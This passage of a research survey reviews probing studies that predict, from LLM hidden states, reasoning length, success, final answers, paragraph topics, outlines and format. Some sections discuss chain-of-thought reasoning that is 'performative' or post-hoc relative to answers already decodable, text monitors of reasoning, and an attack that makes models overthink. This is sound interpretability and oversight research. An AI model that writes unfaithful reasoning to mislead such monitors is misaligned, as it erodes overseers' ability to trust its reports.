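The paper's main result is that routing matches the best model on MATH at about 70% lower cost, but always using the medium setting would save just as much and lose only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. On GSM8K, always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B is slightly cheaper than routing and equally accurate. The router has a clear advantage over these fixed choices only on AIME, which has 30 problems.

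These comparisons may also overstate the router's performance. The results use a different value of $\lambda$ for each dataset (0.10, 0.04 and 0.53), and a user would have to choose the value before seeing the results. The probes also don't always transfer well between datasets. A success probe for GPT-OSS-20B at the high setting had an AUROC of 0.86 on MATH when trained on MATH, but 0.66 when trained on GSM8K.

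Routing could still become much more useful with better probes. A router that predicted perfectly which models would succeed could reach 95.7% on MATH for about $6.40.

### Overthinking as a wrong estimate

Reasoning models sometimes write far more than a question needs, which researchers call overthinking. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe an underlying mismatch between effort and difficulty, with models reasoning too long on simple problems and too little on complex ones. They cite Chen and colleagues (2024), who found that on trivial problems reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times more than ordinary models for little gain in accuracy.

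If an early estimate sets the length of the reasoning, overthinking may happen because the estimate is wrong. A question might look hard to the model because it resembles hard questions, or because people find it hard even though the model can solve it easily. Two other studies suggest that length is a poor guide to what a problem requires. Shojaee and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning length rises with complexity up to a point and then falls, even when the model has plenty of tokens left. Palod and colleagues (2025) found that length often reflects how similar a problem is to the training data.

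Hu and colleagues also describe models that reach a correct answer, fail to recognise it and continue checking. This failure to stop could happen even if the model's initial estimate was right, so a bad estimate can't be the whole explanation.

Sheng and colleagues tested whether their length probe could detect overthinking in advance. They took 100 questions from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and made a second version of each using a known attack that causes models to reason for much longer. The probe predicted significantly longer reasoning for the altered versions. This is some evidence that the probe works outside maths, but it may have reacted to the altered text itself. The difference between the two groups also doesn't show how often a detector would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

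The main difficulty is that a length probe doesn't measure whether long reasoning is necessary. It would give a high estimate both for a hard proof and for a simple question that the model is about to overthink. A detector of overthinking also needs an estimate of how much reasoning would be enough. The success probes for GPT-OSS-20B's low setting could provide one. If such a probe predicts success with little reasoning, and a length probe predicts a long response at the high setting, the model will probably overthink the question. Researchers could test this by running the flagged questions at both settings and checking whether the extra reasoning improves the answers.

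## Predicting the final answer before the reasoning is written

A reasoning model may also write more than it needs to because it keeps going after it has an answer. Suppose a prompt asks whether a sentence contains an anachronism, and the sentence describes a soldier at Iwo Jima talking into an iPhone. The model has probably detected the clash by the end of the prompt, even if the instructions tell it to reason before answering. The answer comes last in the text but takes little computation, so a probe may find it at the start of the response. A probe is less likely to find an answer that early if it takes ten steps of arithmetic to work out.

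Predicting a model's answer is different from predicting whether that answer will be right. A probe that detects only a question's difficulty can often predict whether the model will succeed, but not whether it will choose option B or option C. A probe that predicts answers could be perfectly accurate even for a model that is always wrong. But if the model is usually right, the probe's accuracy is hard to interpret, because predicting the model's answer is almost the same as predicting the correct one.

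### Yes-or-no answers at the end of the prompt

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion about the order of three objects was right, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt included four worked examples with reasoning and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probe read the hidden state $h$ at the final colon.

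For each task, the researchers computed the difference-in-means vector $w$ between the training questions the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no". The probe's score for a new question is the cosine similarity between $h$ and $w$.

They randomised whether "yes" was option A or option B, so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter. The table gives the AUROC on 500 test questions per task, and then how many percentage points writing a chain of thought added to the model's accuracy.

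| Model | Anachronisms | Logical deduction | Social norms | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 / +4.1 | 0.688 / −0.2 | 0.996 / +2.6 | 0.924 / +9.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 / +0.4 | 0.878 / +24.2 | 0.996 / −1.2 | 0.956 / +11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.988 / −10.4 | 0.707 / +3.4 | 0.993 / −0.4 | 0.808 / +7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.996 / 0.0 | 0.690 / +10.8 | 0.998 / −1.4 | 0.903 / +11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 / +11.8 | 0.778 / +10.2 | 0.998 / −0.6 | 0.961 / +7.4 |

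The researchers tested every layer and report the best one, which makes the scores slightly too high, but this can't explain values near 1.

The probes also do more than detect the correct answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right. If half of the true answers were "yes", the correct answers would predict the model's answers with an AUROC of 0.67 if the errors were evenly divided between "yes" and "no", or 0.80 if they all went in one direction. The probe's AUROC was 0.988, so it must predict most of the model's mistakes too, unless many of the errors were responses without a readable answer.

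Cox and colleagues sampled the responses at random, so an AUROC this close to 1 is possible only if the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same question.

The probes did worst on logical deduction. The researchers think models work out these answers while writing, since this task benefits most from a chain of thought. The table only partly supports this. Sports questions benefit almost as much on average (9.4 points, compared with 9.7), yet their answers are much easier to decode. The pattern reverses within logical deduction, where Gemma 2 2B gains nothing from reasoning and has the lowest AUROC, while Gemma 2 9B gains the most and has the highest. Small models may be answering the logic questions partly at random. If so, no probe on the prompt could predict their answers. Sampling several responses per question would test this.

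In another test, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each model and task, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer immediately. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the model changed its answer at most 20% of the time. These included all five models on logical deduction, where the probes did badly. A model can evidently give the same answer without its reasoning even when this simple probe can't find the answer at the colon. It may compute the answer from earlier parts of the prompt only when it has to give one.

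A model can still change an answer that a probe has decoded. The probes predicted the models' answers about anachronisms almost perfectly, but the models changed 52% to 78% of those answers when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a misleading version.

### A concept or an answer

To see what the probe directions represent, Cox and colleagues converted them into scores for words in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words included "impossible" for anachronisms in several models, and "unacceptable" and "inappropriate" for social norms. Many others were meaningless in context, such as "Hotspur" for logical deduction, so this is suggestive evidence at best.

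The researchers conclude that the probes detect general concepts relevant to the task, such as implausibility, and not a dedicated feature that encodes "my answer is A". This makes the high scores less surprising, because a model asked whether a sentence is implausible represents its implausibility while reading it, and that is enough to predict the answer. Cox and colleagues also found that adding the probe's direction to the model's activations during generation often changed the answer, which shows that the direction can affect the answer. But they did not report how well a classifier that reads only the question would predict the answers.

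The same probes were much less accurate on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, except on anachronisms, where the AUROC was still above 0.9. The researchers suggest that reasoning models determine more of their answers while writing.

### When the answer appears during reasoning

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly test recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA with 198 questions. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final choice in three ways:

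- **Attention probe.** This probe gives each position so far a learned weight, averages the hidden states with those weights and predicts an option from the result.
- **Forced answering.** The researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model choose immediately.
- **Text monitor.** Gemini 2.5 Flash read the reasoning so far and reported which answer it indicated, or "N/A" if it indicated none.

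Linear probes on single tokens performed close to chance. The researchers think no single token in a long chain of thought reliably contains the answer, so a probe has to combine many tokens. The answer was decodable from the second half of DeepSeek-R1's layers and the last three quarters of GPT-OSS's.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, well before the monitor was. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative" because the model continues to write as if it were undecided. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% confidence to DeepSeek-R1's eventual choice right after the prompt, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

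The researchers quantified the difference by comparing how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where the probe and the monitor improved at almost the same rate. For GPT-OSS, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so the gap differed much less between easy and hard questions in that model.

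Part of the early gap comes from the monitor's instructions, which told it to report an answer that the text indicated and let it reply "N/A" instead of working out the question itself. Gemini could probably have predicted DeepSeek-R1's choice on many of the recall questions without seeing any reasoning, simply by answering them correctly. The gap therefore shows that DeepSeek-R1 hasn't yet stated its answer, though an outside reader might still be able to guess it. But a small probe trained on a few thousand questions is unlikely to have learned the history or law needed to answer new ones, so it must be getting the answer from the hidden states.

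Boppana and colleagues also tested distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux and found that smaller models' final answers were harder to predict early in the reasoning. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Results for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions were similar to one another, and the full model's answers were the most predictable early on. A question that one model answers from recall can therefore require reasoning from another.

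Some apparent changes of mind do seem to reflect uncertainty. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Steps in which the model reconsidered, backtracked or expressed a sudden realisation made up 2.0% of steps in these responses, compared with 4.5% in the others. Such steps came before changes in the probe's estimate in some cases and after them in others, depending on the model, the dataset and the size of the time window.

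Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, examined cases in which the reasoning clearly mattered. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B on maths, logic and science questions, and excluded any response where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. After each sentence $i$, they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence $p_i$ in it. They then looked for the sentence that raised confidence most:

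$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In GPT-OSS-20B's responses to MATH problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually emerged in one jump. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in Gemma and after 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than difficulty, which Boppana and colleagues emphasised. However, Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the models could answer immediately, so the two studies partly cover different situations.

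They call the text after the jump "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed numbers in GPT-OSS's solutions to competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they changed numbers up to the jump and removed the rest. But changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers, so the later text has some effect.

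### An answer or the next name in the text

A probe that reads hidden states during reasoning may detect an option the model is about to mention instead of the one it will finally choose. To separate these possibilities, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes of the same kind at the token just before the model named a wrong candidate. One probe predicted the candidate about to appear, and the other predicted the final answer.

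One experiment used artificial logic puzzles that Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning. A probe of the model's hidden state predicted the next name correctly in 96.6% of cases, where chance was 23.4%. A probe for the final answer was right in 22.1%, where chance was 18.6%. The hidden state therefore contained far more accessible information about the next name than about the final answer. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

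Accuracy in predicting the final answer was also at chance at the end of the prompt and 16 tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion. It then rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. A high score averaged over a whole response could therefore come mostly from positions just before the model writes the answer.

This doesn't overturn the results of Boppana and colleagues. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with a probe that read all of the reasoning so far, they could decode the final answer much more easily than the next option mentioned. The two experiments differed in task, model and probe, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. The objection is also weaker at the end of the prompt, because the model usually starts with some reasoning rather than the name of an option.

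### What stopping early saves

If the answer is already available, a program could stop the reasoning and save the remaining tokens. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 when the probe's confidence reached a threshold and used the probe's choice as the answer. On MMLU-Redux, a 95% threshold saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The paper's summary reports savings of up to 80% on the first benchmark and 30% on the second with similar accuracy, presumably at other thresholds.

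The probe's confidence was well calibrated on both datasets, even though the researchers had trained it only on MMLU-Redux. When it gave an option 80% confidence, that option was right about 80% of the time, which makes a confidence threshold useful.

Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise when an answer had become final, a method that also works for questions without fixed options. On MATH, the typical saving was 35% for GPT-OSS-20B, 48% for Qwen3-14B and 55% for Gemma. The Gemma probe stopped too early in 16% of cases and missed the jump in 25%.

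These savings are measured against letting the model finish its reasoning. For easy questions, it is simpler to turn reasoning off or choose a lower setting, which requires no access to hidden states. A probe is most useful when easy and hard questions are mixed and nobody knows in advance which are easy.

### Correctness without an answer

A hidden state can contain a good estimate of whether the model will succeed without containing the answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on trivia questions to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it would be right. They tested three model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The direction a probe learned from trivia also predicted success on other datasets of factual questions. A single direction can't encode the different answers to all these questions. It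 seems to track the model's confidence, since its score also correlated strongly with whether the model replied "I don't know".

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) made similar predictions for maths problems. They trained a nonlinear probe on 10,000 examples for each model and dataset, split equally between right and wrong responses, and compared it with BERT, a small language model that reads only the text. The table gives accuracy before the model generates its first response token; chance is 50%.

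| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B, BERT | Llama-3.1-8B, probe | Mistral-7B, BERT | Mistral-7B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 53.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Olympiad | 69.1% | 76.4% | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| cn-k12 (Chinese school exams) | 66.2% | 69.1% | 65.5% | 67.1% |

The probe is always better, but most of what it predicts is already apparent from the question. Each test set has 1,000 examples, so the smallest advantage, 1.6 percentage points, could easily be due to chance. The researchers also limited responses to 512 tokens. If they counted unfinished solutions as wrong, the probe could have succeeded partly by predicting which solutions would exceed the limit.

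For Llama on the Olympiad problems, the probe was about as accurate at the start (76.4%) as after the complete response (75.9%). Afzal and colleagues suggested that the early states might already contain the final answer, so they interrupted the model and asked for it. Halfway through the response, the model gave its eventual answer in only 28 of 100 cases. Even after 99% of the response, it did so in only 57, so the abrupt request probably caused some of the failures. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the early states contain the answer. The probe's predictions of success may be stable only because the problem remains equally hard throughout.

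Code gives a clearer measure of success because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Di Cicco's pre-generation probe predicted success on coding tasks much better than prompt length did. Di Cicco also let the model try to repair its failed programs. The model solved only 20 of the 266 tasks it had failed at first, even though it had up to four more attempts and could see its previous code and the error message. Most failures therefore weren't bad luck on one attempt, and the probe was predicting something fairly stable about which tasks this model could do. The probe could have done this even if the model had no representation yet of the program it would write.

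### Numbers and distributions

Numerical answers are useful for testing how much of an answer the pre-generation state contains, because the first digit reveals little about the whole number. Llama-2-7B writes each digit as a separate token, so 73 and 7,300 start with the same token. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave this model a series of numbers to continue and trained nonlinear probes to predict the next number from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt.

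A single probe for all sizes would concentrate on the largest numbers, where errors are biggest. The researchers therefore split each target $y$ into an order of magnitude $m$ and a scaled value $r$:

$$m = \lfloor \log_{10}|y| \rfloor, \qquad y = r \cdot 10^{m}$$

For 7,300, $m$ is 3 and $r$ is 7.3. The probe predicted the order of magnitude, $m$, correctly more than 90% of the time. The earlier numbers in a series often have the same order of magnitude as the next one, so this accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

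The results for series with values between −1 and 1 are more informative. Piskorz and colleagues sampled 100 continuations of each series and trained a probe to predict their mean. The probe's mean squared error was 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the series and 0.087 for repeating its last value. The probe's error for the greedy output was higher, at 0.015. They suggest that the greedy output is harder to predict because it depends on choosing the digits one at a time.

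They also trained probes to predict the spread of the sampled numbers. For a quantile $\tau$, such as 0.9 for the value that 90% of samples fall below, the probe's estimate $q$ has this loss for each sample $y$:

$$\max\big(\tau(y-q),\;(1-\tau)(q-y)\big)$$

With $\tau = 0.9$, the loss for guessing too low is nine times the loss for guessing too high by the same amount, which pushes the estimate up to the 0.9 quantile. On the artificial series, the predicted 90% intervals contained about 91% of the model's samples. So the pre-generation state contains information about both the typical value of the model's output and its uncertainty.

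This could make numerical forecasts cheaper. If the model's outputs have mean $\mu$ and variance $V$, and the true next value is $x$, then the average of $N$ samples has an expected squared error of

$$(\mu - x)^2 + \frac{V}{N}$$

More samples reduce only the second term. For series between −1 and 1, the probe used one pass through the model to predict the true next value about as well as the average of 20 to 25 samples did. But training the probe required sampling from the model many times for each of thousands of series.

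The probes were less reliable on unfamiliar data. When Piskorz and colleagues trained them on real series and tested them on other series from the same collections, the 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the samples. The share fell to 82.1% on collections not used in training, and to 67.7% for a probe trained only on artificial series.

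## Predicting paragraph topics, outlines and format

Probes for numbers or multiple-choice options have a fixed kind of target, but the next paragraph of an article could be about almost anything, so a classifier can't be given a complete list of topics. For open-ended content, researchers therefore use decoders that turn a hidden state into text, and compare that text with what the model wrote.

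Pochinkov and colleagues built two such decoders, which they call ParaScopes, for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. They collected the model's responses to up to a million prompts. Each prompt included a type of text, a title, a vague list of topics and an approximate length. They split the responses at double line breaks, which gave them about 10 million paragraphs. Both decoders read the hidden states at the double line break, the last token before a new paragraph.

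### Two ways to turn a hidden state into text

The simpler decoder transplants hidden states from the original response into a prompt that contains only a start marker and a double line break. The researchers replace Llama's hidden states at the line break, in every layer, with the stored ones and let the model write up to 128 tokens. The model has no access to the original article, so if the new paragraph resembles the original one more than expected by chance, the information must have come from the transplanted states. This decoder needs no training, but it only finds information that the model can use without its normal context.

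The other decoder is a linear map, and it relies on a separate system called SONAR. SONAR's encoder compresses a passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and its decoder turns such a vector back into nearly the same passage. Pochinkov and colleagues trained the map to predict the SONAR vector $\hat s$ of the next paragraph:

$$\hat s = Wz + b$$

Here $z$ contains the normalised outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts of each of the last 12 layers. SONAR's decoder then converts $\hat s$ into text.

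Each of the 24 parts outputs 3,072 numbers, so the linear map $W$ has about 75 million weights (24 × 3,072 × 1,024). The researchers fitted these weights to 100,000 paragraphs. A nonlinear version was not appreciably better.

The two decoders tend to fail in different ways. One original paragraph described a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The linear map produced a paragraph about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, while the transplant produced a template with blanks for the year, the place and the field. Another paragraph began "In conclusion, the concept of meritocracy". The transplant reproduced the first five words and then continued with "nothingness". The hidden state evidently contained the opening of a concluding paragraph but not its subject, or not in a form the model could use. In the original article, the model could get the subject from the earlier text.

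### Measuring similarity in revealed tokens

Pochinkov and colleagues scored the decoders by converting each decoded paragraph and its original into vectors with a text-embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and calculating the cosine similarity. Because a value such as 0.5 is hard to interpret by itself, they also scored paragraphs that the model completed after being given an empty prompt followed by the first $k$ tokens of the real paragraph. If a decoder matches the score for $k = 5$, its output is about as close to the original as a paragraph written from the first five tokens.

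As a best-case comparison, they gave the model the whole preceding text and had it write the paragraph again. The new paragraph differs from the original only because of random sampling. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini also graded how well each paragraph's subject and details matched the original.

| Source of the paragraph | Cosine similarity | Related subject or closer | At least basic shared details | Shared details with supporting facts |
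|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – | – |
| Transplant | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Five tokens revealed | 0.50 | 55% | 55% | 17% |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Regeneration | 0.82 | 99% | – | 79% |

The linear map's cosine similarity score is a little over halfway between the scores for an empty prompt and regeneration. The map is much better than the transplant at identifying the subject, but it almost never recovers specific facts. GPT-4o-mini rated only 2% of the linear map's paragraphs as mostly coherent, compared with 53% of the transplant's. These ratings and the 55% subject score for five tokens come from an earlier write-up of the experiments by Pochinkov and colleagues. The transplant's detail score shows that the hidden states contain some facts that the linear map misses, so neither decoder gives an upper limit on the information in the hidden states.

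"Five tokens" here describes how much information the hidden state holds about the paragraph, not how far ahead it predicts. The first five tokens also give more information in some paragraphs than in others. One paragraph in the data was the heading "Simple Recipe for an Organic One-Pot Pumpkin Soup", preceded by a formatting mark. Its first five tokens show that a recipe is coming but not which dish. On subject match, revealing ten tokens scored 51%, slightly below the score for five, so the comparison with revealed tokens is unreliable on that measure. The ten-token test left out paragraphs shorter than 20 tokens, which may explain the difference.

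Some of the transplant's score comes from ordinary next-token prediction. The transplanted states include the last layer, from which the model computes the next token, so the transplant usually produces at least one correct token even if the states hold no information about later text.

A more serious problem is that articles stay on the same subject. In an article about migraine, the next paragraph will probably be about migraine too, so a decoder that detected only the current subject would score well on subject. The empty-prompt baseline is too weak to rule this out. A better baseline would predict the next paragraph from the text so far, without using hidden states.

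*Using Base LCM to Monitor LLMs* describes an experiment of roughly this kind. It used a Large Concept Model, which predicts sentence embeddings instead of tokens, to predict the paragraphs that a language model would write next. The best version reached a cosine similarity of 0.53, close to the linear map's 0.55, but the texts and the embedding model may differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable. If the scores were still close in a fair comparison, the linear map's score wouldn't be evidence that the hidden states contain more information than the text does.

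### Outlines of whole documents

Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to decode an outline of the whole response from the hidden state at the line break after the prompt. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarise each response in four or five points, converted these summaries into SONAR vectors, and trained another linear map to predict the vectors.

The decoded outline matched the subject of the real one at least moderately in 54% of cases, but shared at least minimal details in only 24%. For single paragraphs, 57% shared at least minimal details. An outline about student loans was decoded as "1st Grade School Expenditure", followed by "Increased Expenditure" repeated many times. Another, about the discovery of the small human species *Homo floresiensis*, was decoded as an outline about small dinosaurs. The researchers also graded the order of the points, and they describe the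 outline results as relatively weak in everything except the general subject.

They suggest that the model may not plan an outline at all, or that it may represent one in a form that a linear map can't read. They lean towards the first explanation because their other experiments suggest that the model mostly prepares only the next paragraph.

The subject scores are a reason to doubt the decoder instead. Every prompt contained a title and a list of topics, so the model had access to the subject, though perhaps not at the token the decoder read. The decoder still missed the subject in almost half of the cases, so its failure to recover details is weak evidence that no outline exists. The subject matches are no evidence of planning either, because the prompt already gave the subject.

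SONAR itself may also lose much of an outline. The researchers checked this for paragraphs by encoding and decoding the originals, which gave a similarity of 0.94. For outlines, their upper limit for comparison came from summaries written by another model, Gemma 3 27B, which never passed through SONAR. Encoding and decoding the real outlines would show how much detail SONAR can preserve.

### When the next topic appears

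The transplant method comes from *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues, 2024). The study prompted Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, to write about one topic and then about an unrelated one. Across 1,000 texts from 20 topic pairs, the transplanted paragraphs averaged 0.79 in similarity to the originals, compared with 0.70 for two revealed tokens and 0.03 for an empty prompt.

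These scores are far higher than the later ones for Llama, probably in part because the task was easier. A paragraph could open with the name of its topic, so knowing the next token was sometimes almost enough to identify the topic. In informal tests of more complex topics in the 2024 study, the transplant recovered only part of them. For "alternative energy storage", the model wrote about alternative energy sources but left out storage.

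In the later study, Pochinkov and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B again to find where information about the second topic first appears. They transplanted hidden states from each of the ten tokens before and after the paragraph break, generated 64 continuations per position, and compared them with the original second paragraph. They prompted the model not to name either topic, so that the first word would reveal less. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, the similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. Most of the information about the next topic therefore becomes readable at the break. The higher score after the break is less interesting, because the model has already started writing about the second topic.

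The researchers call this behaviour relatively myopic and suggest that the model forms its plan just in time. But the prompt specified both topics, so the model could retrieve the second one from the prompt at the break and didn't need to represent it at every token of the first paragraph. The experiment doesn't show when a model selects its next topic if the prompt doesn't specify one.

The method is also biased toward the text that comes next. A hidden state from the middle of a sentence in the first paragraph will make the model continue that sentence, so the state could contain the second paragraph's topic without that topic appearing in the continuation. A probe trained to detect the second topic at the same positions would be a fairer test of when the information becomes available.

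To test whether the line break itself causes the change, Pochinkov and colleagues replaced one of the surrounding tokens with a double line break and transplanted the hidden state from that position. When the inserted break was five tokens before the real one, the similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45, compared with 0.12 for ordinary tokens before the break. When it was five tokens after, the similarity was 0.31. An early line break can apparently make the model retrieve the next topic, but the effect varied a lot between tokens, and the researchers conclude that it doesn't happen in general.

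The peak in this experiment was 0.62 at the real break, where the replacement should change nothing, but the earlier experiment gave 0.48 there. The two experiments may have scored the continuations differently, so small differences between them mean little. In the transplant, swapping layers between two prompts changed the topic most at about 60% to 80% of the model's depth, which also gives a rough location within the network.

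### Decoders for larger models

Researchers have since trained language models to describe hidden states in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) inserts hidden states into the prompt of a second model, which learns to answer questions about them. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the training used about a million examples and included predicting the tokens around the saved states. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compares methods that describe hidden states of Qwen3.6-27B in phrases of several words, but its targets are intermediate concepts needed to fill in a blank, not upcoming paragraphs.

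At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied a related method to Claude Opus 4.6, a far larger model than Llama-3.2-3B. One copy of the model describes a hidden state $h$ in a text $z$, and another reconstructs the hidden state from that text alone. They train both to minimise

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

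where AR is the reconstructing model. A description scores well only if it contains enough information to recover the hidden state, so the method needs no labels and no list of topics.

In one test, the prompt contained the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of the hidden state at the following line break mentioned a rabbit several times, and Claude then ended the second line with "rabbit". This is still only a single word one line ahead, not the content of a paragraph. The same description also mentioned a header, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that specific details like this are often false but usually fit the theme of the text, and they put more trust in claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

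A fluent decoder also makes it harder to tell what the hidden state contains. Suppose the state records only that the text is a children's poem about a carrot. The decoder could mention a rabbit based on this alone, even if the original model had not yet represented one. Pochinkov and colleagues raised this concern about complex probes, and it applies much more strongly to a decoder that can write plausible continuations itself.

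### Story events and a baseline from the text

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, avoided text decoders by choosing labels that apply to any plot. They generated 500 stories with each of four open-weight models of 24 to 32 billion parameters, and had GPT-6 Sol divide the stories into 23,355 main events. Each event received one or more of three labels, for a change within a character (such as a decision), between characters (a quarrel) or in the story's world (a fire). In a check on 30 stories, 92% of the events were accepted by at least two of the three human judges.

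A linear probe on the model's hidden state at the end of each event predicted the labels of later events. The main comparison was with probes trained on text embeddings of the story so far, a kind of baseline that the ParaScopes experiments lacked. All the stories came from the same prompt, "Write a long story", so the probes couldn't succeed by detecting differences between prompts.

The table shows the average precision for the next event, averaged over the three labels. Average precision is high if the probe ranks events with a label above events without it, and for a random ranking it roughly equals the label's frequency. The first two columns are calculated from the differences that Jung and colleagues report.

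| Model | Label frequency only | Better of two text predictors | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.472 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.430 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.472 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.466 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

A probe on the hidden states outperformed the text predictors in all four models, but the text predictors alone achieved 57% to 81% of the probe's improvement over label frequency. An embedding of only the recent text did better than these predictors in three of the models, but worse than the probe. From the second event onwards, the probe no longer significantly outperformed both main text predictors in any model, though it still outperformed label frequency for at least four events.

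Compared with a text baseline, the study gives clear evidence only for the next event, which often begins a few hundred characters later. Without that comparison, it would have seemed to show that these models plan the kind of event several steps ahead. The baseline's embeddings came from a general-purpose model, and a model fine-tuned to predict story events might reduce the advantage over the baseline further. However, the study used only three broad labels, and a model could represent a specific later event that they don't capture.

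### Predicting the format

A model asked to compare three phones could respond with a table, a bulleted list or ordinary paragraphs. No published probe seems to predict, before the model writes, whether a response will use lists, tables, code, JSON (a structured data format) or headings. Apart from the order scores for decoded outlines, there seems to be no test of whether hidden states predict the order of sections in a long document.

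In the closest experiment, Ashok and May (2025, *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*) used a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the response would follow a required format. Each prompt contained a factual question and required the answer to be either exactly three bullet points or JSON with certain fields. The probe made a prediction only if its confidence passed a threshold, which they set so that at least 90% of such predictions were right on validation data.

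Compliance with a JSON format was harder to predict than compliance with bullet points. On two of the three datasets, the JSON probe made confident predictions for at least 8% of the prompts, and at least 84% of those predictions were right. On the third, it made none. Without knowing how often the model breaks the format, it is hard to say whether 84% is better than always predicting compliance. The probe may also be detecting that a question is hard to answer in JSON, rather than a representation of the layout.

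Hidden states contain information about the type of text a model is reading. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on Mistral-7B's hidden states to distinguish code, narrative, speech, instructions and explanations. They reached an F1 score of 0.98 on these five types and 0.71 on eight types of web text, better than the same classifiers on a copy of the model with random weights. But they averaged the hidden states over the whole passage, so the results don't show whether the model represents the type of a text before writing it. They leave the prediction of upcoming types to future work.

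One ParaScopes sample gives a small hint about format. The original paragraph was a quotation from a company president. The linear map produced a sentence in quotation marks but with little of the original content, while the transplant wrote only a heading, "Expected outcomes:".

A proper test would have to account for the first token, which often reveals the format. A hash sign starts a heading, a vertical bar starts a table, and three backticks start a code block. Researchers could use prompts that leave the format open, keep only the responses that begin with an ordinary sentence and change format later, and check whether the probe predicts the change better than a model given the same text.

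## How many steps ahead the information reaches

The experiments on paragraphs and stories gave clear evidence that models hold information about the next paragraph or event, but no clear evidence that they hold information about later ones. How far ahead this seems depends on whether researchers count tokens or reasoning steps, because a model may write dozens of tokens for one step.

### The next four tokens

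*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how many tokens ahead the information reaches. The researchers used GPT-J-6B, an older open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J writes "New York City". The model predicts "New" from the hidden state at "in", and the researchers tested whether that state also reveals "York" and "City".

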